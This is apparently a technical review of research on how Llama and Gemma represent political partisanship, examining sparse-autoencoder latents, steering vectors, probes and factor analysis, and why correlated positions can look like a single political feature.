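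But we would expect much the same pattern from safety training. Developers train models to avoid offensive statements about social groups, and Llama refuses most when it has to speak as a conservative on contentious social issues. The results from the ablated Gemma are also ambiguous. Kabir notes that some of its null responses were failures to follow instructions, which may have come from the loss of some other capability, though generic safety-style replies were more common.

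Other studies of the same Llama model also suggest that it has conservative representations. Tam's rightward edits made it argue against Medicare for All and a $15 minimum wage. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, who also worked mainly with this model, found that their probes gave conservative moral stances much higher acceptability scores when the model had a conservative persona than when it had a liberal one. Llama could still lack conservative representations on particular issues, such as LGBTQ rights, but a general shortage seems unlikely.

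One way to separate the two explanations is to ask Llama how a typical conservative would answer each question, without asking it to answer as one. If it predicts the answers correctly on the questions it had refused, it has the relevant knowledge, and the refusal comes from being asked to speak in that role. If its predictions are no better than chance, Kabir's account becomes more plausible. Repeating the comparison on more models would also help, because Gemma and Llama differ in their training data, safety training and SAEs, and any of these could explain the difference in refusals. Kabir lists the use of only two models of similar size as a limitation, along with the reliance on American political categories.

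## Splitting the partisan direction into sparse latents

Tam started from a direction that already steers the model, the partisan direction at layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and calculated how much each latent contributes to it, first in *The Amplifying Mirror* and then in *The Neutral Mask*. Kabir had instead ablated a group of latents together.

### What each latent adds to the score

An activation's partisan score is its projection on the partisan direction, $h \cdot w$, and positive scores mean Republican. An SAE writes $h$ as a bias, a sum of latents and an error. Taking the dot product of every term with $w$ gives

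$$h \cdot w = b_{\text{pre}} \cdot w + \sum_i a_i\,(d_i \cdot w) + e \cdot w$$

The number $d_i \cdot w$ is the latent's alignment with the partisan direction. A latent's contribution to the score is its activation times its alignment, as in this invented example:

| Latent | Activation | Alignment | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| B | 2 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| C | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

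Latent C aligns best with the partisan direction, but latent A contributes more to the score because it is four times as active. If the bias adds 0.15 and the error subtracts 0.05, the score is 0.70, and ablating A lowers it to 0.30.

The equation holds for any SAE and any direction, even a random one. An SAE with 64 active latents splits every score into 64 contributions, whether the model computes with 64 political variables or with one. Finding many contributing latents is therefore not evidence that the model uses many political variables.

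*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) explains why feeding a direction such as $w$ directly into the SAE's encoder gives misleading latents. The paper tested a direction that steers how willing Gemma 2 2B is to accept correction. The encoder's bias outweighed the direction, so the output was almost the same as for a vector of zeros, with the top latent at 95.04 for the direction and 89.06 for the zeros. Also, about half of the latents active on the paper's prompts were more active on the side that the direction points away from, and representing this requires negative values, which the encoder can't return.

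Tam avoids both problems by using the decoder directions, but alignment can also be misleading. Mayne and colleagues describe a latent that looked relevant although it rarely activated for either kind of prompt. Its direction was nearly opposite (a cosine of −0.82) to that of a latent that did matter. Similarly, a latent could align with the Republican side only because it points away from a Democratic latent. Multiplying the alignment by the latent's activation solves this, since a latent that never activates contributes nothing.

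### A dictionary of congressional tweets

Tam's first SAEs used the standard penalty on total activation. They reconstructed the activations accurately, but more than 27,000 of their 32,768 latents were active for an average activation, so they couldn't reduce the partisan signal to a few latents. She switched to TopK SAEs with 64 active latents. Separate SAEs for each layer worked best for her purposes. Compressing the activations first lowered AUC by about two points, and an SAE shared by the middle layers did about as well but lost the detail needed to edit one layer.

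To measure how much partisan information the dictionary keeps, Tam trained a second probe on the latents' activations. At layer 18, its AUC was 0.911, compared with 0.935 for the probe on the raw activations. The latent probe's AUC rose from 0.53 at the first layer to 0.944 at the last, where the gap between the two probes closed. Tam concludes that partisanship is spread over many directions in the middle layers and concentrated in fewer latents in later layers.

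The closing gap shows that the last layer's dictionary loses little partisan information. That information may still be spread across many latents, because the probe can use all 32,768 of them. Probes restricted to the best one, five or twenty latents at each layer would test whether a few are enough. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports a similar gap on a non-political task, where probes on the residual stream beat SAE latents at detecting whether a question can be answered, as long as the test data resemble the training data.

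Tam then ranked the latents by the size of their coefficients in the second probe and read the thirty tweets that activated each top latent most. Five of the first ten had recognisable political content:

| Latent | What its strongest tweets have in common | Party of the top 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 9036 | Attacks on the Biden administration over the tax service, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy | 30 Republican |
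| 19268 | Voting rights, democracy and progressive legislation | 30 Democratic |
| 27699 | Republican opposition | 30 Republican |
| 27872 | Crime and inflation | 29 Republican |
| 12677 | Abortion and guns, as social justice issues | 28 Democratic |

The other five were harder to interpret. One was latent 7612, which activates on heated rhetoric from both parties. Tam says it ranked high because its activation varies a lot. Alternatively, the probe may use it as a correction. If angry language from either party slightly activates latent 9036, subtracting some of latent 7612's activation makes 9036 a better sign of party. A latent can therefore have a large coefficient without being partisan by itself.

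### Before and after alignment training

*The Neutral Mask* compares the Instruct model with the base model. Meta trained the base model only to predict text, then trained it further on example answers and on preferences between answers to make the Instruct model. Tam calls this second stage alignment training. She gave both models the same 84 prompts and projected their layer 18 activations onto $w$.

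| Partisan score over 84 prompts | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

The Instruct model's scores vary much less than the base model's, and its text is more balanced. The base model scored highest on the prompt about the Heritage Foundation, which it completed in the foundation's own voice. The Instruct model introduced the foundation as a conservative think tank and listed its positions. On abortion access, the base model wrote "a right, not a privilege", while the Instruct model began to summarize the arguments on each side.

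Tam concludes that alignment training keeps the base model's partisan direction and compresses the variation along it. We can't yet say that the direction survived, because she trained the probe only on the Instruct model. For this reason, she warns against reading the base model's scores as partisan, though the completions suggest they partly are. A probe trained on the base model's own activations for the same tweets would show whether the two directions match.

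The compression is clearer, but it may not be specific to politics. For example, if the Instruct model received the prompts in its chat format, they would all end in the same tokens, which could make the activations more alike in every direction. Comparing the spread along a few unrelated directions would help test this. The balanced style also appears outside politics, as in the Instruct model's answer that the best way to cook a steak is "a matter of personal preference".

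### Why the five latents fall silent

The five political latents occasionally activated in the base model. Latent 9036, for instance, activated on the Heritage Foundation prompt. In the Instruct model, all five were at zero on all 84 prompts.

Whether that is right depends on which model's activations the SAE was trained on. *The Neutral Mask* doesn't name the model, but its five latents have the same numbers as those in *The Amplifying Mirror*, which studied only the Instruct model, and similar descriptions. Latent numbers are arbitrary, so two separately trained SAEs would almost never give similar latents the same numbers. The SAE must therefore be the one trained on the Instruct model.

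The five latents are active in the Instruct model when it reads congressional tweets, which is how Tam found the tweets that activate them. They are off only on her 84 prompts, and that is normal. With 64 latents active per prompt, 84 prompts can activate at most 5,376 different latents, so at least 84% of the dictionary must stay off on every prompt. The true share is higher because some latents activate on more than one prompt.

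The base model did activate these latents on the same prompts, so alignment training probably changed something. But the SAE was not trained on the base model's activations. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports that SAEs from the middle layers of Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model transferred well in both directions, while those for an early Gemma model did not.

Even an SAE that transfers well from a base model to its chat version can use different latents for the two. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and found that the SAEs reconstructed the chat models' activations only slightly less well. But on tokens where the base and chat activations had clearly diverged, only 10–50% of the latents active in either model were active in both. Since many latents change in this way after alignment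 training, we would need to know whether political latents go silent more often than others before interpreting their silence as a norm of political neutrality.

### Where the Republican-looking average comes from

Tam used the decomposition to explain why the Instruct model's average score is 0.169, on the Republican side, although its text is balanced.

| Part of the average score | Value | Share |
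|---|---|---|
| SAE bias | 0.114 | 68% |
| Latents | 0.041 | 24% |
| Error | 0.014 | 8% |

She attributes the bias term, 0.114, to the average position of congressional tweets along the partisan direction. But Republican tweets average 0.080 and Democratic ones −0.086, so the average over all tweets must lie between those numbers and can't be 0.114. The SAE learns the bias in training, and a different SAE could put some of it in the latents instead.

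The latents' share is small because large contributions cancel. On a typical prompt, about 34 Republican-aligned latents add a total of 0.232 and about 30 others subtract 0.191. The largest contributor is latent 32143, which responds to numbered lists, cited statistics and formal investigative writing. With an average activation of 1.2 and an alignment of 0.027, it adds about 0.03, or about 14% of what the Republican-aligned latents add. Tam reports this contribution as 79.4% of the latents' net total, which makes the latent look dominant. That total is so close to zero that several other latents could each have a large share of it too.

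The average score is also a different question from what separates the parties. For that, we can subtract the average decomposition of Democratic tweets from that of Republican tweets:

$$\bar s_R - \bar s_D = \sum_i (\bar a_{i,R} - \bar a_{i,D})(d_i \cdot w) + (\bar e_R - \bar e_D)\cdot w$$

The bias cancels because it is the same for both parties, and so does any latent that is equally active in both parties' tweets, whatever its alignment. The left side is 0.166 in Tam's data, and the terms on the right would show whether a few latents or hundreds account for most of it. For steering vectors, Mayne and colleagues also recommend encoding the two sides of the contrast separately and then subtracting.

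### Steering with single latents

To see which latents affect the text, Tam also steered with five of them one at a time, two from the political group (9036 and 19268) and three that she classifies as register, meaning style of writing. For each, she added a multiple $\alpha$ of the latent's unit direction at layer 18, with $\alpha$ set to −6, −3, 0, 3 or 6. She did the same with the whole partisan direction for comparison, and ran both models on 12 prompts, for a total of 360 completions per model.

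| Direction added at $\alpha = 6$ | Change in score | Divided by 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole partisan direction | +12.00 | 1.00 |
| 9036, attacks on Biden | +1.46 | 0.12 |
| 25717, energy, taxes and spending | +1.29 | 0.11 |
| 32143, formal writing | +0.44 | 0.04 |
| 9202, institutional voice | −1.16 | −0.10 |
| 19268, progressive advocacy | −1.28 | −0.11 |

If all the pushes had the same length, the last column gives the cosine between each latent and the partisan direction. The absolute numbers are less reliable. Adding six units of a unit vector should change the projection onto that vector by 6, not 12, and the alignment of 0.027 given for the formal-writing latent implies a change of 0.16, not 0.44. Rescaling the score could explain either discrepancy but not both, so the ratios are only approximate.

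The score changes are the same in both models because each change is just $\alpha\,(d_i \cdot w)$, which would be identical in any model, including an untrained one. Tam takes the match as a sign that the Instruct model's representations still respond to steering while its text doesn't, but only the completions are evidence of how the models respond.

Without steering, the base model called diversity programmes in the federal government "not only a good idea" but the law. With latent 9036 at 6, it called them "a joke". The Instruct model kept describing what the programmes are designed to do. On the steak prompt, latent 9036 made no real difference in either model.

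The progressive latent's effect is less clear. With it, the base model called the diversity programmes a moral imperative, but it had favoured them without it too. The model wrote that abortion is "a right, not a privilege" both with and without the latent, but with it, the text that followed was about a ban on federal funding instead of a shortage of providers. Only one of the three political examples Tam shows for the base model changes position. She doesn't count positions over all the completions, so we can't tell how typical that example is.

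Tam concludes from these results that alignment training cut the causal path from partisan directions to the text. This is hard to reconcile with *The Amplifying Mirror*, where pushing the same Instruct model along the whole direction at the same layer reversed its position on some issues, so a stronger push can still affect the text through that path.

### Why the whole direction can work when its latents don't

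One reason is that a push along latent 9036 moves the partisan score only about an eighth as far as an equally long push along $w$. More than 98% of the push's squared length is in directions that don't affect the score. To move the score as far as six units of $w$ do, we would have to add about 49 units of the latent. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured an average activation length of about 35 in this model, one layer later and on other prompts. A push of 49 would be longer than the activation and would probably ruin the text before making it partisan.

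Steering along $w$ also changes the projections on many latents' directions at once. Adding six units of $w$ raises the projection on latent 9036's direction by about 0.7 and lowers the projection on the progressive latent's direction by about 0.6. Similar small changes occur along every aligned direction in the dictionary, and they all favour the same party. Their effects can add up if later layers use several of these directions.

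Tam also states the strengths in different units in her two papers. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) recommends stating a push as a share of the activation's length, because raw numbers aren't comparable across models. On that scale, the strongest push in *The Neutral Mask* is about 17%. The strengths of 0.15 to 0.3 in *The Amplifying Mirror* are probably shares of the activation's length. If so, those pushes were about 5 to 10 units long, similar to six units of a latent, but entirely along $w$, and would have moved the score roughly 7 to 14 times as far as latent 9036 did.

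Six units may be too little for a single latent. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses strengths of 8 to 14 for single latents in Llama. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used strengths up to 10 in the same Instruct model as Tam, with an SAE trained on that model. They found a latent that made the model bring up AI capabilities in recipes and explanations of car engines. So the Instruct model can respond to a single latent, at least when the latent controls vocabulary.

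None of this explains why the base model changed its answer at a strength of 6 and the Instruct model didn't. The Instruct model seems less sensitive to the same steering, perhaps because its tendency to list perspectives is strong enough to counteract it. Tam generated the Instruct model's completions under the whole direction but doesn't show them, and they would make it clearer how much less sensitive the model is. If they were partisan, the direction can still change the model's text and the latents were too weak to do so. If they were balanced, even the whole direction had little effect at this strength, and that would need to be reconciled with her earlier result. In either case, balanced answers don't prove that a model has lost the partisan information, so developers can't judge how robust a safeguard is from ordinary answers alone.

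### Many issue latents or one party variable

The political latents suggest that the partisan direction combines many separate attitudes, such as views on crime, abortion and voting rights. Each latent aligns only weakly with the direction, which fits this reading because no single attitude should account for much of it. But the same results could come from a model with a single party variable that the SAE has split by topic.

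Suppose that each political tweet's activation is the sum of a topic part of length 8 and a party part of length 1, which points along $w$ for Republicans and against it for Democrats. An SAE could use one latent for crime and another for party. But it has a limited number of active latents, and it saves one if it learns a single latent for "crime as Republicans discuss it". That latent points along the sum of the two parts, so its cosine with the partisan direction is

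$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{8^2 + 1^2}} \approx 0.12$$

This is close to the figure for latent 9036, but we chose the length of 8 to match it, so the agreement shows only that the explanation is possible. The latent's strongest tweets would share both a topic and a party, as the tweets for Tam's latents do. Adding six units of the latent would move the topic by almost 6 and the party variable by only 0.7, so it would steer political positions weakly, while $w$ would steer them strongly. A single variable for party can therefore produce all the results that seemed to be evidence of many variables.

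A small alignment may also result from how the probe works. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the best reading direction had a cosine of 0.47 with the line along which party moved the activations, so a latent that captured the party effect perfectly would still have looked only moderately aligned.

Tam's training data make this kind of division more likely. She had 190,491 tweets and apparently used one activation from each, which gives fewer than six activations per latent. A commenter on *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* guesses that an SAE trained on very narrow text would use its spare latents for niche combinations of concepts. The post itself shows that training text can matter a lot. A single latent from an SAE trained on conversations reconstructed one direction in a small chat model about as well as 32 latents from an SAE trained on general text.

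Tam's latents look more like recurring party messages than positions on single issues. Latent 12677 combines abortion with guns, 27872 combines crime with inflation, and 27699 is about opposing the Democrats in general. Latent 9036 covers criticism of the Biden administration on four issues.

Two steering experiments could help distinguish these interpretations. If the latents represent separate attitudes, amplifying 12677 should change answers on abortion and guns but not on taxes. If they share one party variable, subtracting a latent's component along $w$ before steering should remove its effect on the model's positions and leave only its effect on the topic. Both experiments would require steering strongly enough to change the text and counting the positions the model takes on each issue.

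Neither reading strongly supports the idea of a single core political latent. Of the five latents Tam steered with, the one best aligned with the partisan direction has a cosine of only about 0.12 with it, and hundreds of other latents may be about as close.

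## Why correlated social positions can look like one feature

Tam's issue latents could come from a single party variable that the SAE split by topic. Conversely, a model may store several political positions separately even though researchers find one latent or direction that seems to control all of them. This can happen when the positions tend to occur together, as they do in the United States, where people who want lower taxes are also more likely to oppose abortion.

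### Two positions on one axis

Suppose a model represents each person by an economic position $E$ and a social position $S$. Each is +1 if conservative and −1 if liberal, both values are equally common, and the model stores the positions along orthogonal unit directions:

$$h = E\,u_E + S\,u_S$$

If the correlation between $E$ and $S$ is 0.8, the positions agree for 90% of people and differ for 10%. We can describe the same activations with a shared axis and a difference axis:

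$$g_+ = \frac{u_E + u_S}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad g_- = \frac{u_E - u_S}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The variance is $1 + 0.8 = 1.8$ along the shared axis and $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$ along the difference axis, so the shared axis carries 90% of the total. Moving an activation by $t$ along the shared axis adds $t/\sqrt{2}$ to each position, so steering along it changes answers on both taxes and abortion. The shared axis would therefore look like one political feature to a researcher who found it, although the model stores two.

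Ablation wouldn't reveal the mistake on most inputs. When the positions agree, as they do in 90% of cases, the activation lies entirely on the shared axis, so removing that axis erases both. In the other 10%, the activation lies entirely on the difference axis, so removing the shared axis changes nothing. The table compares this model with one that stores a single leaning and derives both answers from it.

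| Profile | Edit | Two stored positions | One stored leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative on both | none | conservative on both | conservative on both |
| Conservative on both | shared axis removed | no lean on either | no lean on either |
| Economically left, socially conservative | none | left on taxes, conservative on abortion | the same lean on both, or none |
| Economically left, socially conservative | shared axis removed | left on taxes, conservative on abortion | no lean on either |

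Only mixed profiles can distinguish the two hypotheses. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* gives the example of France's National Front, which people often call far right although it supports left-leaning economic policies. An experiment should identify such a person or party without listing their views, because otherwise the model could copy its answers from the prompt.

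The pattern is less tidy if the model stores one position more strongly than the other. Suppose the economic position has length 2 and the social one length 1. The axis with the most variance then tilts toward the economic direction and accounts for 94% of the variance. Removing that axis still erases nearly all of both positions in consistent profiles, but in mixed profiles it shrinks the economic position from 2 to 0.7 and increases the social one from 1 to 1.6. If the model had a single leaning, removing it would erase both positions in mixed profiles too.

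Correlation can also distort directions that researchers learn from labelled examples. In the equal-strength model, subtract the average activation of economic liberals from that of economic conservatives:

$$(u_E + 0.8\,u_S) - (-u_E - 0.8\,u_S) = 2u_E + 1.6\,u_S$$

This direction has a cosine of 0.99 with the shared axis, even though the labels concern only economics. The same calculation with social labels gives a direction that has a cosine of 0.98 with the one from economic labels. Two mean-difference vectors can therefore be almost identical even when the model stores the positions along orthogonal directions. Correcting for the covariance would recover $u_E$ here, as would using matched pairs of texts that differ only in their economic position.

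### Why sparsity can favour bundles

An SAE can have this problem even though it doesn't use labels, because it can make its code sparser by combining correlated positions, as in the earlier example of topic and party.

Without a decoder bias, an SAE that represents the two positions separately needs four latents, one for each side of each position, because activations can't be negative. Each input activates two of them. The SAE could instead use one latent for each of the four possible profiles (liberal on both, conservative on both, and the two mixtures), so that each input activates only one.

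| Dictionary | Latents on per input | Total activation | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate latents | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Four combined latents | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

A standard encoder can compute either code. The latent for consistent conservatives takes the dot product $h \cdot g_+$, which is $\sqrt{2}$ for them, 0 for both mixed profiles and $-\sqrt{2}$ for consistent liberals. The ReLU sets the negative value to zero, so the latent is active only for consistent conservatives. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, but the combined one is sparser, so a penalty on total activation or a tight limit on active latents would favour it. Ablating the latent for consistent conservatives would then erase both positions from their activations, and a researcher might reasonably call it a core conservative feature.

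Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) illustrate this trade-off in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day could save words by calling the pair a "sidewalktree", but that word wouldn't help them describe a tree on its own. Another example is an SAE that already has latents for "red" and "triangle" and adds one for "red triangle".

Sparsity still favors the combined code when the decoder has a bias, though the numbers change. If the bias represents a consistent liberal, the separate code needs only two latents, one to switch each position to conservative, and averages one active latent per input. The combined code now needs one more latent, three in total, but averages only 0.55 active latents per input because the bias alone represents the 45% of people who are consistently liberal.

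An SAE can represent ten two-sided positions with 20 separate latents, ten of them active at a time, or with 1,024 combined latents, one active at a time. The number of combined latents doubles with each added position, and an SAE would not learn all 1,024 if most of the combinations were rare. But if the positions are correlated, a few combinations cover much of the text, and latents for those few may be worth having. The latents for one-party talking points in *The Amplifying Mirror* could have formed this way.

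The example also assumes that all positions are equally strong. If someone's economic position has strength 2 and their social position has strength 1, the best a latent along the shared axis can do is represent both as 1.5, which leaves an error of 10% of the activation's squared length. Peng and colleagues prove a related result for features that occur in every combination with freely varying strengths. Under these and certain other conditions, no dictionary can rebuild the activations exactly with fewer active latents per input than one that gives each feature its own latent, and a smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many. Our example breaks the condition on strengths. Bundling should therefore work best when people's positions agree in strength as well as in direction.

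### What trained autoencoders do with correlated features

When a dictionary is too small, minimizing reconstruction error alone can cause bundling. Suppose the SAE from our example has only two latents and still no bias. If it uses them for the two economic sides, it never reconstructs the social position, so the squared error is always 1. If it uses them for the two consistent profiles, the error is 0 for 90% of people and 2 for the other 10%, an average of 0.2.

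Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this kind of mixing "hedging". Their toy model has two features, each either on or off, which are orthogonal directions in a 50-dimensional space. The first feature is on 25% of the time. An SAE with a single latent has to represent both features.

| How the second feature relates to the first | What the latent learns | Does a stronger sparsity penalty help? |
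|---|---|---|
| Independent | the first feature only | not needed |
| On only when the first is on | the first plus about a quarter as much of the second | no |
| More often on when the first is on | the first plus some of the second | yes, if the correlation is low enough |
| Less often on when the first is on | the first minus some of the second | no |

When the SAE had one latent for each feature, it recovered both features in the two merely correlated cases. So in this toy model, correlation causes problems only when the SAE has too few latents. The sparsity argument above, however, applies even when there are enough latents.

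Liberal views on taxes correlate positively with liberal views on abortion and negatively with conservative ones. If an SAE hedged in the same way, its latent for liberal tax views would include some of the direction for liberal abortion views and subtract some of the direction for conservative ones. Both changes would tilt the latent toward the shared left-right axis.

Chanin and colleagues also measured hedging in language models, mainly Gemma 2 2B. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued the training. If the old latents contained parts of features that the new ones represent, those parts should move out of the old latents. This happened at every dictionary size from 128 to 65,536, and by more than one would expect from random directions, but the effect was far smaller in the larger dictionaries. In one case, they added a single latent, which came to represent style sheets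 in web pages. The old latent that changed most as a result represented the HTML attribute that links to style sheets. Tam's dictionary of 32,768 latents is within the range they tested, but her model is about four times as large as Gemma 2 2B, so we can't assume the same amount of hedging.

A larger dictionary reduces hedging but worsens *absorption*, in which a general latent stays off when a more specific one covers the input. A latent for American cities might fail to activate on New York because New York has its own latent. The sparsity penalty causes this because it is lower for one active latent than for two. A latent for conservative views might stay off on texts about abortion if a more specific latent covers them. Ablating the general latent would then leave the model's abortion answers unchanged, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model represents abortion separately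 from its general leaning.

Latents can also split as the dictionary grows, which casts doubt on whether they are the model's basic, or canonical, units. Peng and colleagues found more stability than this suggests. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match (a cosine of at least 0.7) at each of the five larger sizes.

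They also found that splitting may occur partly because too few latents are active at a time. As the dictionary grew, a latent for inputs beginning with "a" matched that category less well at first, then better. The initial decline disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest. So a useful check on a political latent would be to train larger SAEs with more latents active at a time. A latent that combines economic and social positions should eventually be replaced by separate latents for each, while a latent for a single political variable should remain.

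Peng and colleagues point out that no dictionary can separate two features that always occur together in the training text. If politicians who break with their party on social issues rarely tweet about it, an SAE trained on congressional tweets may have too few examples of mixed positions to learn a separate feature for each one.

Two SAEs can also learn different latents when their training differs only in its random starting values. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three such SAEs on Pythia-70m, a very small language model, and measured the share of latents that had a close match in both of the other SAEs. This share was 64% with 64 latents active at a time, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256, where most latents had almost stopped activating. They also cite an earlier finding that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, a close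 relative of Tam's model, shared only 30% of their latents.

A political latent found in one SAE may therefore be missing from another. Retraining with different starting values would help rule out latents that appear by chance, but it can't rule out latents that combine several correlated positions. In our example, the combined dictionary is sparser than the separate one, so training favors it whatever the starting values.

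### A continuum covered by several latents

So far we have assumed that each position has only two values and that the model represents it along a straight line. But political leaning could be a continuum from far left to far right, and the model could represent it along a curve. In that case, no single latent would match political leaning, even though it is one variable.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, study such curved representations, which they call manifolds. They first tested SAEs on synthetic data with known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. An SAE represented a shape with a small, fixed group of latents only when the number of active latents was about right. When more were active, the SAE spread the shape over many redundant latents.

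Bhalla and colleagues found a similar spread across latents in Llama 3.1 8B at layer 19, one layer after the one Tam edited. Some latents responded to the decade of a calendar year and others to its last digit. No single latent represented the year, but together they covered the whole range. If political leaning works the same way, one latent might cover the moderate left and another the far right. They also suggest that steering with one such latent often fails because it pushes the activation off the curve.

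To find latents that belong together, they recorded whether each latent was on ($s_i = 1$) or off ($s_i = -1$) and fitted an Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i b_i s_i\Big)$$

Here $b_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is on overall. After accounting for all the other latents, the coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if latents $i$ and $j$ tend to be on together and negative if they exclude each other. Latents with strong couplings of either sign form a group. One group corresponded to political bias, and others to temperature and colours.

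This is some evidence that Llama represents political leaning with a group of latents, but the group need not represent a single variable. In the earlier example, economic and social positions are separate but have a correlation of 0.8. If one latent is on for economic conservatives and another is on for social conservatives, an Ising model of the two gives $\tanh J = 0.8$, or $J \approx 1.10$. The coupling is strong because the positions occur together in the text, whether or not the model represents them as one variable. Accounting for other latents removes indirect correlations, but not this direct one.

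### A dominant factor in the answers

Correlated answers, like correlated activations, can make separate social positions look like one feature. In the paper that reported the core political feature, Kabir and colleagues ran a factor analysis on the answers to their 126 test questions before placing the models on a one-dimensional political scale. Factor analysis is a method for explaining the correlations among many answers with a few underlying variables. The table gives each factor's share of the variance for Gemma.

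| Factor | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 37% |
| 2 | 11% | 15% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 8% | 20% |
| 5 to 8 together | 13% | 18% |

Rotation replaces the original factors with combinations of them, chosen so that each question depends mainly on a few of the new factors. The two columns describe the same answers equally well, much as two feature bases can describe the same activations. Before rotation, the method makes the first factor's share as large as possible, which partly explains the 58%. Kabir and colleagues acknowledge the other dimensions but argue that the first is dominant enough to justify a single scale.

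A dominant factor doesn't require a single underlying variable. If $n$ questions all have the same correlation $\rho$ with one another, the first factor's share is

$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}$$

For two positions with a correlation of 0.8, this gives the earlier 90%. Kabir and colleagues' figures imply that answers varied on about 122 of the 126 questions, and for 122 questions a correlation of about 0.57 gives 58%. A model could store 122 separate positions and still produce that first factor if something makes them move together.

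In this experiment, the prompt probably made the answers move together. Eight factors account for all the variance, as we would expect if the data had only nine rows, presumably one for each combination of persona and argument. The persona, which had the largest effect on the answers, was liberal on everything, conservative on everything or absent. None of the nine conditions paired left-wing economics with conservative social views. The first factor may therefore mostly measure how strongly the persona instruction moves all the answers at once.

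Adding the two mixed personas would make this a much better test. If all four profiles were equally common in our two-position model, the positions would be uncorrelated and the two factors would be equally large. If Gemma's first factor stayed just as dominant with the mixed personas included, that would be good evidence for a single leaning in its answers.

### Vectors for separate political axes

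*Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* divides politics into four axes and builds about 10,000 left- and right-leaning statements from them. It then learns separate vectors for each axis in eight models with up to 8 billion parameters.

| Axis | Left | Right | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | equality | market | jobs, taxes, banking |
| Diplomatic | globe | nation | world affairs, immigration, foreign policy, politics |
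| Civil | liberty | authority | civil rights, voting rights, guns, abortion, free speech |
| Society | progress | tradition | technology, religion, education, culture, LGBTQ issues |

In Llama 3 8B, some vectors that should be unrelated or opposed were very similar in the early layers. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* reports a correlation between economic equality, on the left, and civil authority, on the right, of 0.85 at layer 8 and −0.17 at layer 28. (The chart for these numbers covers liberty, progress, authority and tradition, so the text may name the wrong pair.) The method was the same at both layers, so the change must come from the model's activations, although the paper credits its method with separating the concepts. This change suggests that the model itself separates these positions as it processes the text.

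It also means that the number of political directions a study finds may depend on the layer it examines. At layer 8, pushing the activation along one of these vectors would move it nearly as far along the other, but at layer 28 it would not. Most steering studies edit layers between these two, so they need to measure the overlap at the layer they edit.

The separate vectors also worked better on unfamiliar text. A probe trained on a single left-right label was accurate on held-out statements from the same collection, but less so on items from two published political questionnaires. The probes for separate axes stayed accurate on the questionnaires. The model's activations evidently contain more political detail than one direction can capture.

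Steering could show whether the model uses this detail when it answers, but the main experiments steer only the economic axis. Pushing Mistral 7B toward equality produced answers that questioned whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth, and pushing it toward the market produced answers that praised inheritance. Testing whether the economic vector is specific would also require counting the model's positions on immigration, abortion and religion under the same push. If those positions also shifted, the vector might include part of a shared axis, or the model might be inferring a person's other views from their economic ones, as a model seemed to do in Anthropic's experiment with abortion and immigration.

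Each of the four axes could also combine several distinct positions. The society axis, for example, covers religion, education and LGBTQ issues, although someone can be devout and support gay marriage. The two-position argument therefore applies within an axis as much as between axes.

A direction learned from party labels could also contain information about traits that correlate with people's politics, such as religion, gender, education and region. *The Amplifying Mirror* has a hint of this for region, since steering Llama left made it recommend cities like Portland and steering it right made it recommend cities like Omaha. To test for this, one could steer the model politically, ask it to describe an unnamed person, and count how often it makes that person religious, female, a graduate or a resident of the South. One should compare these counts with those from an unedited model whose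 prompt includes the person's party. If steering and prompting shift the descriptions equally, the model may simply be applying learned associations with Republicans and Democrats. A larger shift under steering would suggest that the direction itself contains information about religion or region.

### When a bundle is a real feature

A bundled latent can still be a real feature. Suppose a later layer reads only $h \cdot g_+$ and uses it to choose between Republican and Democratic vocabulary. The model then uses the sum of the two positions as a variable, even though earlier layers stored them separately, so the latent would not be just an artefact of the SAE.

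Statistics on the latents alone can't show whether this is happening. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tested whether each of 512 latents in Pythia-70m helps predict the sentiment of a film review beyond what correlated latents already predict. The method creates a decoy for each latent that has the same correlations with the other latents but no link of its own to the label. It then keeps the latents that clearly outperform their decoys, which in this test were 129 of the 512. Applied to politics, the method could show whether a social latent helps predict party beyond what an economic one does, but not whether later layers use either of them.

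Edits are more informative, provided that they include more than the shared axis. If later layers read only that axis, then any two edits that move the activation equally far along it should have the same effect. Adding $\sqrt{2}\,u_E$ moves it exactly as far along the shared axis as adding $g_+$ does. Adding $g_-$ doesn't move it along the shared axis at all. The two hypotheses then predict these changes:

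| What we add to $h$ | If later layers read only the shared axis | If they read the positions separately |
|---|---|---|
| $g_+$ | taxes and abortion both move right | taxes and abortion both move right |
| $\sqrt{2}\,u_E$ | both move right, as far as with $g_+$ | only taxes move right |
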